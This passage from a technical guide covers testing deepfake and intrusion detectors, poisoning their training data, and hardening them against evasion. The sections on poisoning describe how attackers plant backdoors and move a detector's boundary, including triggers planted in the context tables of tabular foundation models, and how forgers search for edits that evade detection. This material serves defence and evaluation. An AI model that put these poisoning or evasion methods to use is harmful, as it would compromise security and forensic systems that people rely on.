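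A shift in the data can make a detector's threshold wrong or stop the detector from scoring fakes above authentic files. Changing the threshold fixes only the first problem. Suppose a detector measures the strength of one trace, which is 10 in every known fake and 2 in every authentic file, and raises an alarm above 6. If a platform's compression halves the trace, fakes score 5 and authentic files score 1. The detector then misses every fake, but the AUC is still perfect and a threshold of 3 would catch them all. If a new generator leaves a trace of only 2, the same as in authentic files, no threshold helps. If compression instead adds 5 to every file's score, authentic files score 7 and all raise false alarms, although the AUC is still perfect.

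The detector may also have learned something unrelated to forgery, such as the kind of camera or website the authentic files came from. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checks test collections for such shortcuts by fitting only a linear classifier on top of a general-purpose model with no training in forensics. If this classifier does well, much of the collection can be solved without any understanding of forgery, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector can recognize fakes.

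### New generators under controlled conditions

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) aimed to isolate the effect of the generator. They had an AI model describe 271 real clips of one person speaking, then gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators, which produced 2,420 fakes on the same subjects. All clips are silent and have the same length, resolution and compression format. Nine published detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on a newer collection of manipulated faces, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26.

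The averages don't show how widely results differed between generators. One detector had an AUC of 0.93 on Wan 2.2 but 0.27 on Veo 3.1, where it usually rated a fake clip as more authentic than a real one. Performance probably fell overall partly because these detectors were built to detect altered faces, while DF26 consists of wholly generated scenes.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on official statements, using fakes from one open generator at a time, and tested it on the other kinds of clip. The table gives its AUC on four commercial generators it had not trained on, and its average over all ten combinations of generator and generation method.

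| Fakes in training | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older manipulated faces | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Training on one new generator can help a lot with others, but it's hard to guess which. Training on fakes from Wan 2.2 did not improve detection of Wan 2.6, a later model from the same company, and none of the three training sets helped with Kling. An operator who adds a new generator to the training data therefore has to test the others again, including those the detector previously detected well.

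Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used a harder kind of fake. They used nine generators to continue the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public collections, but their average AUC on the new fakes was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average 2.8% to 7.5% of each generator's fakes, compared with the 5% that random scoring would catch.

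The detectors' ranking changed too. For the six with scores on the same earlier collection, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.26 (1 would mean the same order), and different detectors came first on different generators. A buyer who picks the top detector in a public ranking could easily end up with one of the weaker ones for the next fakes that appear.

Human judgement is a poor guide to which fakes a detector will miss. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, an estimated 118 volunteers recognised 53% of the DF26 fakes overall, but only 25% of those that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame. They called real clips fake about as often (24%). Yet the LTX 2.3 fakes made this way were among the easier ones for several detectors. Liang and colleagues conclude instead that videos that mislead people are also hard for detectors, but their evidence for conventional detectors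 is weak. On 633 fakes that all five reviewers took for real, the average AUC was 0.475, hardly different from the averages on all the fakes.

### Files collected from circulation

With controlled fakes, the tester knows where each one came from, but forgers choose their own tools, subjects and edits. In 2024 the non-profit TrueMedia.org ran a free checking service used mainly by journalists and fact-checkers, and later by the public. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) drew its test set from those submissions and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

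Seven people labelled the files. They traced originals, consulted fact-checkers and looked for signs of generation, such as lip movements that did not match the voice. They left out any file they could not decide on. When the team leader checked a tenth of the labels, disagreement ranged from 6.6% for video to 9% for images, mostly over whether a file was clear enough to label.

Chandra and colleagues tested three open detectors for each medium, first as published and then after retraining on 60% of the new data. They also tested 22 commercial models in the versions available in December 2024, without naming which scored what. These are the AUCs:

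| Medium | Open detectors, earlier tests | Open detectors, 2024 files | After retraining | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper's much-quoted summary gives the fall in AUC as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but its own results table gives about 41% for video. All three percentages understate the loss, because an AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance. A detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1.00 to 0.50, has therefore lost all its ability to tell real media from fake.

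The commercial models did better, though none reached 90% accuracy. The audio result overstates their accuracy because some of the labels themselves depended on commercial detectors. When the labellers couldn't tell from an audio file's source whether it was real, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

People submitted files they were unsure about, so the sample probably contains more hard cases than ordinary traffic does. However, it excludes fakes that fooled everyone, because nobody would have submitted them, and files that the labellers could not classify.

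These scores are out of date, since both the fakes and the commercial models have changed. In September 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had spread on social media. Detectors from universities and a US government programme reached AUCs of at most 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Several commercial image tools exceeded 0.94, while the best of three commercial video tools reached 0.78. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored higher than every dedicated tool, with 0.97 on images and 0.85 on video. Some paid general-purpose models can look things up online, so a good score on well-known political fakes may partly reflect published fact-checks.

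Accuracy figures from this database are hard to interpret because most of its items are fake. A program that called everything fake would be right on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that, and none of the video tools did. The most accurate image tool was right 93.5% of the time and missed 5.5% of the fakes. There were only about 32 authentic images, so those figures imply four false alarms, a rate of 12.5%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 28%.

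The commercial video tool with the highest AUC missed 66% of the fakes at the standard threshold. (The paper's text describes these errors as real videos labeled fake, but the same measure is zero for a model that labels everything fake, so it must count missed fakes.) As with the compressed files in the invented example, the tool's scores ranked videos better than its labels classified them. Lin and colleagues doubt that users could fix this by moving the threshold, since they usually have no files already known to be real or fake with which to set it.

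Even the newer test is dated. Most of its fakes are from 2023 and 2024, and none is later than September 2025. Six of the seven generators in DF26 were released after that.

### What ordinary editing does

Lin and colleagues also compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured their files, and for most detectors the AUC changed by less than 10%. They suspect the change was small because social media platforms had already compressed and resized the files, leaving little for further processing to remove. To measure the effect of processing, a tester has to start with files that have not already been compressed or resized.

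In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on edited versions of 105 images from five generators. They searched forums, photography tutorials, software sites and other public pages for image-editing advice, only some of it meant to defeat detectors. A language model turned the advice into 156 small image-processing programs. Neither the programs nor their settings used any detector's output. For each image and program, the model proposed five settings, and the researchers discarded results with an SSIM below 0.75. They counted a success if a detector classified any remaining version as real.

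| Detector | Caught before editing | Attack success rate, average program | Attack success rate, best program | Still caught after best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 96% | 3% | 46% | 52% |
| SIDA-13B | 94% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| FakeShield | 61% | 12% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 22% | 67% | 23% |
| CommForensics | 46% | 22% | 96% | 2% |
| AIDE | 81% | 23% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that fakes missed at first are still missed after editing. After editing, FakeVLM and FakeShield missed almost the same share of the fakes they had caught at first, but one still caught half of all the fakes and the other a third.

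The table's average is closer to what a forger would achieve by picking a program without knowing the detector, but it still overstates that forger's success because it counts the best of five settings for each image. To reach the maximum, a forger must know which program works best on that detector. Li and colleagues assume a forger who can submit images and see the verdicts, which makes it possible to search for that program.

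They also tried combinations from a pool of eight programs, with up to 1,275 versions of each image. For every detector, at least one version evaded detection for more than 80% of the images. But they had chosen the pool for its success on the same images, and a forger would need the detector's verdict on many versions. The result suggests a risk for public services that allow unlimited queries, but it doesn't measure how often a single edited upload would succeed.

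The success rates cover only generated images. A detector that labels all grainy images real would therefore get the opposite score from one that labels them all fake, though neither can tell generated images from authentic ones. Exposing the detector that labels them all fake would require testing it on authentic photographs put through the same programs.

Detectors can do worse on video. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing clips on social media, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4% across five configurations of detectors built on language models. This figure, too, covers only fakes, so the detectors may have lost the ability to tell real from fake, or they may just have begun to label everything "real". *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark, by the identity-checking company Sumsub, in which simple quality changes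 defeated most open detectors.

### False alarms and robust training in CivicBench

If detectors often flag authentic footage of politicians, anyone caught on camera can call the recording fake and cite the detector's verdict. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how often detectors flag real clips as well as how often they miss fakes. The researchers wrote 1,350 descriptions of speeches, debates, protests and similar scenes and had eight open generators render each one, producing 10,800 fakes. The politicians in them are invented, so other researchers can use the clips freely. The 2,632 real clips come mainly from official channels such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin.

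The detectors were trained on a general collection of generated video, without any CivicBench clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each threshold during training to flag 5% of real clips. The published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political footage and 15.9% to 25.9% of clips from the US State Department, though no one had tampered with these clips.

For the main comparison, the researchers reset every threshold so that 5% of CivicBench's own real clips triggered false alarms. They also made optimised changes of up to two steps out of 255 per pixel, both to hide fakes and to make real clips look fake (which they call "framing").

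| Measure | Six ordinary detectors | Four built to resist attacks | Tau-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, unaltered clips | 0.45–0.78 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.94 |
| Fakes caught, unaltered | 1–36% | 18–39% | 78% |
| Fakes caught under attack | 0–4% | 0–29% | 67% |
| Real clips flagged after framing | 49–100% | 5–97% | 14% |

Tau-Anchor is the researchers' own detector. They started from an image model already trained on attacked pictures and retrained its last layers on attacked clips, both real and fake. An added term in the loss pushes the fakes nearest the threshold further above it. This term contributed less than the starting model and the retraining. Standard adversarial training on the same starting model caught 75% of the unaltered fakes, compared with 78% for Tau-Anchor, and the two did equally well under attack at two steps. When the researchers left the starting model unchanged and trained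 only a final linear layer, the detector caught 18%.

The low figure of 5% for framing belongs to one of the detectors built to resist attacks. That detector also caught only 18% of the fakes, which shows why a report should include both error rates. At the threshold from its own training, it flagged 35% of unaltered real clips.

Robust training worked well on new generators, but results varied. Tau-Anchor's AUC was 0.946 on two generators included in its training data and 0.956 on four that were new to it. It fell to 0.906 on newer versions of two familiar generators, so a version update can be harder to handle than an unfamiliar product. On a different collection, the official statements in DF26, the AUC was only 0.715, though none of the other published detectors exceeded 0.462.

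The real and generated clips have different origins, so a detector could separate them by frame rate or by how many times they had been compressed. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.957 for Tau-Anchor using real clips sampled at the same rate as the fakes. When they compressed 924 of the real clips the way a generated clip would be, no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. These checks make an obvious shortcut unlikely, but they can't rule out less obvious ones.

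### Accident and intent

A test set can show which files a detector fails on, but not why those files look the way they do. Chandra and colleagues found that background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18% and raised the rate of missed fakes by 26%. Forgers often add music, which may be to cover flaws in a cloned voice or because short videos usually have it. The reason for resizing or recompression is even harder to infer, since a platform may apply them to every upload.

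In the earlier calculation, whether hardening was worthwhile depended on the share of attempts that attackers adapt to evade the detector. An operator who counted every missed fake that had been recompressed as an adapted attempt would greatly overestimate that share. Comparing missed fakes with authentic uploads of the same kind helps avoid this error. If 80% of both groups carry a certain edit, the edit is no evidence of intent to evade. If 80% of the missed fakes but only 5% of the authentic uploads carry it, deliberate evasion is more likely, though the generator or a popular editing app might also be the cause. The clearest sign of deliberate evasion is one account submitting the same fake several times, with a different edit after each refusal.

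A fix for an accidental failure also tends to last longer than a fix for a deliberate one. If the platform's compression causes the misses, the operator can retrain on compressed files and expect the gain to hold until the platform changes its settings. A forger who edits files to evade the detector can switch to another edit the next day. But anyone who notices an accidental weakness can exploit it, so it would be unwise to leave one in place because nobody seems to be exploiting it yet.

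Platform processing sometimes undoes the changes a forger makes to evade a detector. In CivicBench, 74% of the optimised changes that had evaded one ordinary detector still worked after typical upload re-encoding, and conversion to a lower resolution undid more of them. A file can therefore contain a deliberate change that no longer works, and a test on the final upload would record an ordinary detection.

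### Running the test

The first step is to keep whole generators out of the training data. A random split by file puts fakes from the same generator in both the training and test sets, so it mostly measures whether the detector recognizes generators it was trained on. Newer versions of a familiar generator should count as separate generators, as Tau-Anchor's results suggest. The tester then reports the detection rate for each generator, because an average can hide one whose fakes the detector nearly always misses. About 100 fakes from each is a reasonable minimum, though a measured rate of 50% could still be off by ten percentage points either way.

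A second test set should contain recently circulated files, with the date and source of each and labels that don't depend on any detector. It shows how well the detector works on what people actually post, but seldom why it fails. As Shykula and colleagues point out, such collections often lack a record of the generator, so the cause could equally be the compression, the source or the subject. A tester therefore also needs the controlled set, which can separate these causes. It also helps to report how many files the labellers could not label and how many the detector rejected without processing. Chandra and colleagues left rejected files out of each detector's score, which suits a comparison of models but not an operator who has to handle every upload.

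*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) asks whether scores carry over to other generators, platforms, compression methods and communication channels. To test platforms, compression and channels, the tester can send clean originals through each route that files take in practice, such as an upload to the platform, a forward through a messaging app or a phone line. Authentic files have to take the same routes as the fakes, or the detector may score well by recognising the processing.

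The tester has to fix the threshold before any of these tests, using authentic files that won't be used again. A threshold chosen on the test files shows only what the detector could do if the correct labels were already known. The detectors in CivicBench had a target of 5% false alarms but produced two or three times as many on new footage. Testers can see such a gap only if they keep the threshold from training. Checking a low target takes many authentic files, because even if 300 of them raise no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

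Finally, the false alarms on processed authentic files belong beside the detection rate. Suppose two detectors each catch 900 of 1,000 fakes and flag 10 of 1,000 authentic files before processing. After a platform has compressed everything, and with the thresholds unchanged, the counts are:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Authentic files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 300 |
| B | 700 | 10 |

A tester who processed only the fakes would choose A, because the processing seems to hardly affect it. If one upload in a hundred is fake, then among 100,000 uploads A would catch 880 of the 1,000 fakes and raise 29,700 false alarms, while B would catch 700 and raise 990. About one in 35 of A's alarms would be for a fake, compared with about two in five of B's.

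## Protecting the training data from poisoning

Operators have to retrain their detectors to keep up with new traffic and new generators, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

### How outside data gets in

Few attackers can edit a company's training database, but many can send the company data that will end up in it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), which often collect malware for training. The ways to poison a detector's training data differ mainly in what an outsider can contribute and who labels it.

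| Route | What an outsider can contribute | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Captured traffic | Any connection the network accepts | Often the current detector, by accepting or rejecting it |
| User reports | A file or message, with a claim about it | The person reporting, unless someone checks |
| Shared threat feeds | Samples sent to any contributing organisation | The contributor |
| Scraped media | Pictures and recordings posted online | Whoever judges the website or account |
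| Federated updates | Changes to the model's parameters | Each participant, in private |
| Examples supplied at prediction time | Rows in a reference table | Whoever maintains the table |

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model together. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends a server the resulting changes to the model, but not the data. The last row of the table covers newer models that need no training on the task and instead read a set of labelled examples each time they classify something.

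In a dirty-label attack, the planted data have wrong labels, such as malicious flows marked benign. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct and the attacker relies only on the data's content. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, but checking the labels won't find them.

### The poisoner's problem

Poisoning contains one optimisation problem inside another. The operator trains the model by choosing parameters θ that minimise the loss L on all the data. The attacker chooses which data to plant, knowing that the operator will then do this:

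max G(θ*), over all P in S, where θ* minimises L(θ, C ∪ P)

C is the clean data, P is the planted data, and S is the set of data the attacker can plant. G measures the attacker's gain from the trained model. The attacker would have to train a model on P to evaluate even one choice of it exactly, so practical attacks use shortcuts.

G depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants general degradation maximises errors on ordinary inputs. One who wants a targeted error needs the detector to pass one particular input, such as a planned upload to a particular server. One who plants a backdoor maximises the number of malicious inputs that pass once they carry the trigger. General degradation is the easiest of the three to notice, because the detector visibly gets worse.

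### Moving a detector a little at a time

Anomaly detectors are vulnerable to targeted errors because they often learn from data they have accepted as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple detector that averages its training data to find a centre and raises an alarm when a new point lies further from that centre than a fixed radius. Their attacker can add data but not change or delete any. Because the detector ignores points it rejects, the attacker places points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack that is to pass later. Each point moves the centre and the boundary in that direction.

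Suppose a detector watches how many megabytes a server sends each hour. Its centre is 100, it accepts values within 20 of the centre, and every day it retrains on the values it accepted. If an attacker supplies 5% of those values, all at the upper edge, and the rest average out at the centre, the centre moves up by 0.05 × 20 = 1 a day. After 30 days it is at 130, and the detector accepts an upload of 150. If the operator limits each source to 1% of the data, an attacker with one source moves the centre by 0.2 a day and needs 150 days to move it as far.

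Those figures are a worst case, because they assume that the ordinary values drift upwards with the centre, as they might on a growing network. If ordinary values all stay at 100, they pull the centre back. The new centre each day is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (old centre + 20), which settles at about 101. For a share p of planted data, it settles at

100 + 20p / (1 − p)

so the attacker needs more than half of the data to push the centre past 120. Beyond that point the detector rejects the ordinary values and learns only from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov likewise prove that a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic puts a strict upper bound on what the attacker can gain, and their experiments with real web traffic agreed closely with their bounds. They also analyse a limit on false alarms. A moving centre leaves some ordinary values outside the accepted range, so an operator who investigates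 a rise in alarms may discover the poisoning early.

A detector is also easier to poison if it discards old data. Earlier work by Nelson and Joseph found that if a detector keeps all its data, the number of planted points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. Kloft and Laskov showed that the number grows only linearly if the detector keeps a fixed number of points. For example, if a detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker supplies all the new ones, moving the centre by five radii takes about 147,000 points when the detector keeps everything, but only 5,000 when each new point replaces an average old one. However, a detector that keeps everything adapts very slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

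*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a more complex detector for backbone networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how traffic on many links rises and falls together, and it flags traffic that departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra traffic of varying volume along it, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. In earlier experiments by the same group, the detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data, and 24% when the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. A slower attacker, who increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, had a 50% chance of evading detection.

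### Backdoors in network detectors

A backdoor can require far less data than this. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) tested clean-label backdoors on detectors that summarise each machine's connections over 30 seconds. Their attacker can add connections but can't remove any or change the labels. The attacker estimates which features matter most to the detector and finds a short run of real botnet connections that gives those features extreme values. Software under the attacker's control then makes the same connections amid ordinary traffic that the operator will label benign. The detector learns to associate the pattern with benign traffic, so the botnet can later hide its activity by including the same connections.

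On recordings of one botnet, poisoning 0.1% of the training data gave an attack success rate of up to 70% against a detector made of decision trees, and poisoning 1% brought it to 95%. A neural network was more resistant, with success rates of roughly 40% to 70% or a little more, depending on the trigger's design. Ordinary performance barely changed. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.04 on average.

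Keeping the detector private gives little protection, because estimating the important features from a small set of similar traffic worked at least as well on average as probing the detector. The choice of features gives more protection. When the neural network used features that another network had learned by compressing blocks of 100 connections, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 63% of the time with 10%. Even these success rates required a trigger that took up half of each block.

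Severi and colleagues also tested whether a standard anomaly filter, trained on clean data, could find the poisoned points. At 1% poisoning, the filter's area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099. A perfect filter would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.01 if the tested data were also 1% poisoned. The filter did better than guessing but would have sent analysts far more clean data than poisoned data.

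In federated learning, an attacker can join as a participant. *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) tested this with malicious participants who set one traffic feature to its highest value in their own data, as a trigger, and labeled those flows benign. When 10% of participants were malicious, 63% to 65% of attacks carrying the trigger evaded the shared model, in groups of 20 to 500 participants. When 20% were malicious, at least 96% of such attacks evaded it. These are dirty-label attacks, but no one else can inspect the labels because the data never leave the participant.

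With one malicious participant in ten, the share of attacks that evaded detection ranged from 17% to almost 100%, depending on the feature used as the trigger. The most effective trigger was a particular connection-state value, but over 64% of attacks with that value also evaded an unpoisoned model, so poisoning accounts for at most 36 percentage points of its success rate. Anyone testing for backdoors should first try the trigger on a cleanly trained model, since otherwise ordinary evasion can be mistaken for poisoning. Merzouk also warns that changing the connection state may stop the attack from working. The experiment changed feature values directly and did not test this on real traffic.

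### Backdoors in face-forgery detectors

An attacker can poison a media detector without changing the labels by adding a faint pattern to genuine pictures that someone later collects as examples of authentic faces. The detector may then classify a fake with the same pattern as genuine. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) added such a pattern to 10% of the training videos for three detectors in *Poisoned Forgery Face*.

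Of the three detectors, Xception learns from both real and fake videos, while SBI and Face X-ray learn only from real faces and make their own fakes by blending them. This gives SBI and Face X-ray some protection, because a pattern planted in the real faces is also copied into the fakes, so the detector sees it under both labels. Liang and colleagues overcame this protection with a pattern that changes as much as possible when the picture shifts slightly, as happens during blending.

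They measured success with a "backdoor AUC", the chance that a fake with the trigger scores as more authentic than a fake without it. A value of 0.5 means the trigger has no effect.

| Detector | Ordinary AUC, clean training | Ordinary AUC, poisoned training | Backdoor AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.997 |
| SBI | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Face X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Like any AUC, this one does not measure the share of fakes that pass at the threshold in use. The trigger lowered SBI's average score from 56 to 16, on a scale where 100 means certainly fake. Strong JPEG compression reduced SBI's backdoor AUC only to 0.78.

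People noticed signs of manipulation in 37% of the fakes with this trigger, compared with 50% to 88% for five older triggers, so a reviewer who looks through the training pictures would miss many of them. The attacker's main obstacle is the amount of data to poison. Poisoning 10% took about 72 videos here, but it would take 100,000 pictures against an operator who trains on a million scraped ones. Liang and colleagues did not report how the attack performs when a much smaller share is poisoned.

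### Poisoned examples at prediction time

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and can then classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples, called the context. An operator can update a detector built on such a model by editing the context table, and so can anyone else with access to that table. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled rows from two public intrusion datasets.

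Ten poisoned rows, 0.5% of the context, were enough to plant a backdoor. Each carried a trigger and a false "benign" label. The models then classified 96% to 100% of malicious rows with the trigger as benign, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99%. Wrong labels without a trigger did much less damage. On one dataset, relabelling at a 20% level left TabPFN-2.5 with 98.9% accuracy and TabICL with 88.2%.

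However, the backdoor was not very realistic. Its main trigger set features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check might catch and real traffic might be unable to produce. The attacker also had to write false labels into the table. Nassiri and colleagues then tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class had no systematic effect, but they tried only that way of choosing rows, so a more effective one may exist.

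They also report that the backdoor never worked on XGBoost, a conventional decision-tree model. But they trained XGBoost on clean data, so this result is no evidence that it resists poisoning. Severi and colleagues poisoned the training data of a similar kind of model, and their attack worked.

### Evidence from detectors in use

All these results come from researchers who poisoned their own models, mostly with public data. There is much less evidence that criminals have poisoned detectors in commercial use. Severi and colleagues cite surveys in which companies name poisoning as a critical threat, but those surveys measure concern, not incidents. Operators cannot use the experiments to estimate how often poisoning happens.

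A backdoor could also go unrecorded more easily than most attacks. It hardly affects ordinary accuracy, and when someone uses it, the result looks like any other missed attack. To show that poisoning was the cause, the operator would need the original training data and a record of each item's source. Many of the defences below depend on the same records, so they are worth keeping even if the risk seems low.

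### Defences and what gets past them

The easiest defence is to limit, before training, how much data any one source can contribute. As the drifting centre shows, this slows an attack that depends on volume, or stops it if ordinary data counteract it. It does little against an attack that needs only 0.1% of the data, unless the limit is below that. The operator also has to recognise when several accounts belong to one source. Five accounts that each supply 1% can do as much as one that supplies 5%, so a limit per account works only where accounts are hard to obtain. In federated learning, this means verifying participants' identities before they join.

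Next, someone can check labels, preferably by a method that doesn't rely on the current detector or on the person who submitted the data. This works against false reports and the poisoned context rows, but a small sample may miss them. If an analyst checks 100 of 2,000 rows at random, the chance of seeing at least one of ten poisoned rows is only about 40%, so it is better to check every row in a table that small. Clean-label attacks pass even a complete check because the labels are correct. Automatic filters that remove suspicious data can help, but they may also discard a lot of benign data, as Severi and colleagues point out.

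After training, the operator should test the new model on a trusted holdout set of examples from controlled sources that outside submissions cannot change. A drop in the detection rate or a rise in false alarms would reveal general degradation. To catch targeted errors, the set also needs examples near the decision boundary. In the drifting example, a test value of 125 would start to pass on day 5, giving the operator 25 days' warning before 150 passes. A holdout set will usually miss a backdoor because none of its examples carry the trigger. After poisoning, SBI's AUC on ordinary test data changed by less than 0.003, too little to suggest an attack.

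A comparison with the previous model can reveal changes that the holdout set doesn't cover. The operator runs both models on the same recent inputs and has someone examine those that only the old model flags. These may include the planted data. But a slow attack makes each new model almost the same as the last. The drifting centre moves by only 1 per day, which could easily be ordinary variation, but a comparison with the model from a month earlier would show a change of 30. Keeping an old reference model as well as the latest one is therefore worthwhile. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor if the trigger doesn't appear in the recent inputs.

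If any of these checks fails, the operator can roll back to an earlier model and retrain without the suspect data. The operator needs saved copies of the models and the data, and some idea of when the poisoning began, because the restored model must predate it. Rolling back discards whatever the detector has since learned about new attacks or generators.

Repairing a poisoned model is hard to rely on. Liang and colleagues tried four published methods on SBI, including further training on clean data and removing neurons that might carry the backdoor. The backdoor AUC was 0.85 before repair and between 0.81 and 0.86 afterwards. Tabular foundation models are easier to clean because the poison is in the context, not in the model's parameters. Deleting the bad rows removes it at once, if the operator can find them.

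### How often to retrain

Retraining can put an evader's knowledge of the model out of date, but each retraining brings a poisoner closer to the goal. In the drifting example, planted values can be at most 20 above the current centre, so at a 5% share each retraining moves the centre by at most 1, and the attacker needs 30 retrainings. That takes 30 weeks if the operator retrains weekly, 30 days if daily and 30 hours if hourly. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* examines attacks on industrial-plant detectors that learn continuously, including cases where the plant's own controls work against the attacker.

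Frequent retraining can also help against poisoning if the detector keeps only recent data, because planted examples then drop out of the training set after the attacker stops sending them. An attacker who wants to use a backdoor months later would have to keep planting examples and risking discovery.

An operator can slow poisoning and still keep the daily changes that hinder evasion by holding new data back before training on them. Suppose the detector retrains every day, but on the values it accepted 14 days earlier. Those values can lie no more than 20 above the centre at that time, so the centre now rises by 1 every 14 days, and the detector would accept 150 only after about 420 days. The delay also gives analysts two weeks to find and remove bad data before any model trains on them. However, the detector also takes two weeks longer to adapt to legitimate changes, such as a new backup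 system that sends more data at night, and will raise false alarms in the meantime.

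## Making the model harder to evade

Attackers can still alter inputs at the time of use, even if the training data is clean. Defences against this range from dropping a few features to running the model a thousand times on every input. It makes sense to try the defences that need little computation first, because some of the more demanding ones have been tested only against attackers who did not know about them.

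### Removing features an attacker can easily change

Padding packets gains an intruder nothing if the model never receives packet sizes. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, score each feature of a flow from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that an attacker can change the feature freely without breaking the connection or the attack. The score is the fifth root of the product of five numbers:

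| Property of the feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and similar fields, otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature, rising steadily to 1 at 255 values |
| Number of correlated features, c | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ |
| Attacker's access | 0 if the other machine sets it and nothing the attacker sends affects it; 0.5 if it depends on several things the attacker sends; otherwise 1 |
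| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for averages and standard deviations, otherwise 1 |

A single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose a flow's duration has many possible values and two correlated features. Its score is the fifth root of 0.625, or 0.91. The average gap between packets, with the same correlations, also depends on the whole flow, so its score is the fifth root of 0.3125, or 0.79. elShehaby and Matrawy class features at 0.87 or above as highly perturbable, so the duration is rated high and the average gap only medium. Yet the password guesser in the earlier example changed both at once by waiting two seconds. Changing an average isn't hard, even if setting it to an exact value may be. The values in the table are judgements, and elShehaby and Matrawy encourage operators to adjust them.

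In two public datasets, 35% and 38% of the features were highly perturbable, while 43% and 53% scored zero for perturbability. When elShehaby and Matrawy trained four kinds of model on only the zero-scoring features, accuracy hardly changed. On one dataset, a neural network's accuracy fell from 98.83% to 98.79%. False alarms on that dataset rose by up to about 10%, depending on the model (calculated from the reported precision and recall). That increase matters more to an operator than the change in accuracy.

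If a detector is already running, the operator can replace the risky features with their training averages without retraining the model. This is quick, but it does more harm than the drop in accuracy suggests. When high- and medium-scoring features were masked this way, the neural network's accuracy on the other dataset fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%, but its false alarms rose from about 3 to about 330 for every 10,000 correct alarms. A random forest that had caught practically every attack missed 5% of them after the masking. Retraining the models with the same features masked avoided nearly all of this loss.

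An attack that alters only the removed features can't change the score, whatever the attacker knows about the model. The protection therefore depends on whether attackers can alter the remaining features. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed eight papers on attacks that modify traffic and concluded that most of the affected features were in the high class and a few were in the medium class.

The zero scores are less convincing for some attacks. An intruder who wants to get into one file server can't choose a different address, but one who uploads stolen files to a rented server can choose its port and country. The tested models' inputs included the destination's region and the application inferred from the port. These features might make attacks too easy to identify in a staged dataset, which would help explain the near-perfect accuracy. Operators should score the features separately for each kind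 of attack and measure accuracy again on their own network's traffic.

### Training on the worst change within a budget

Media detectors have no safe features to fall back on, because a forger can change any pixel or sound sample. The usual defence there is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as
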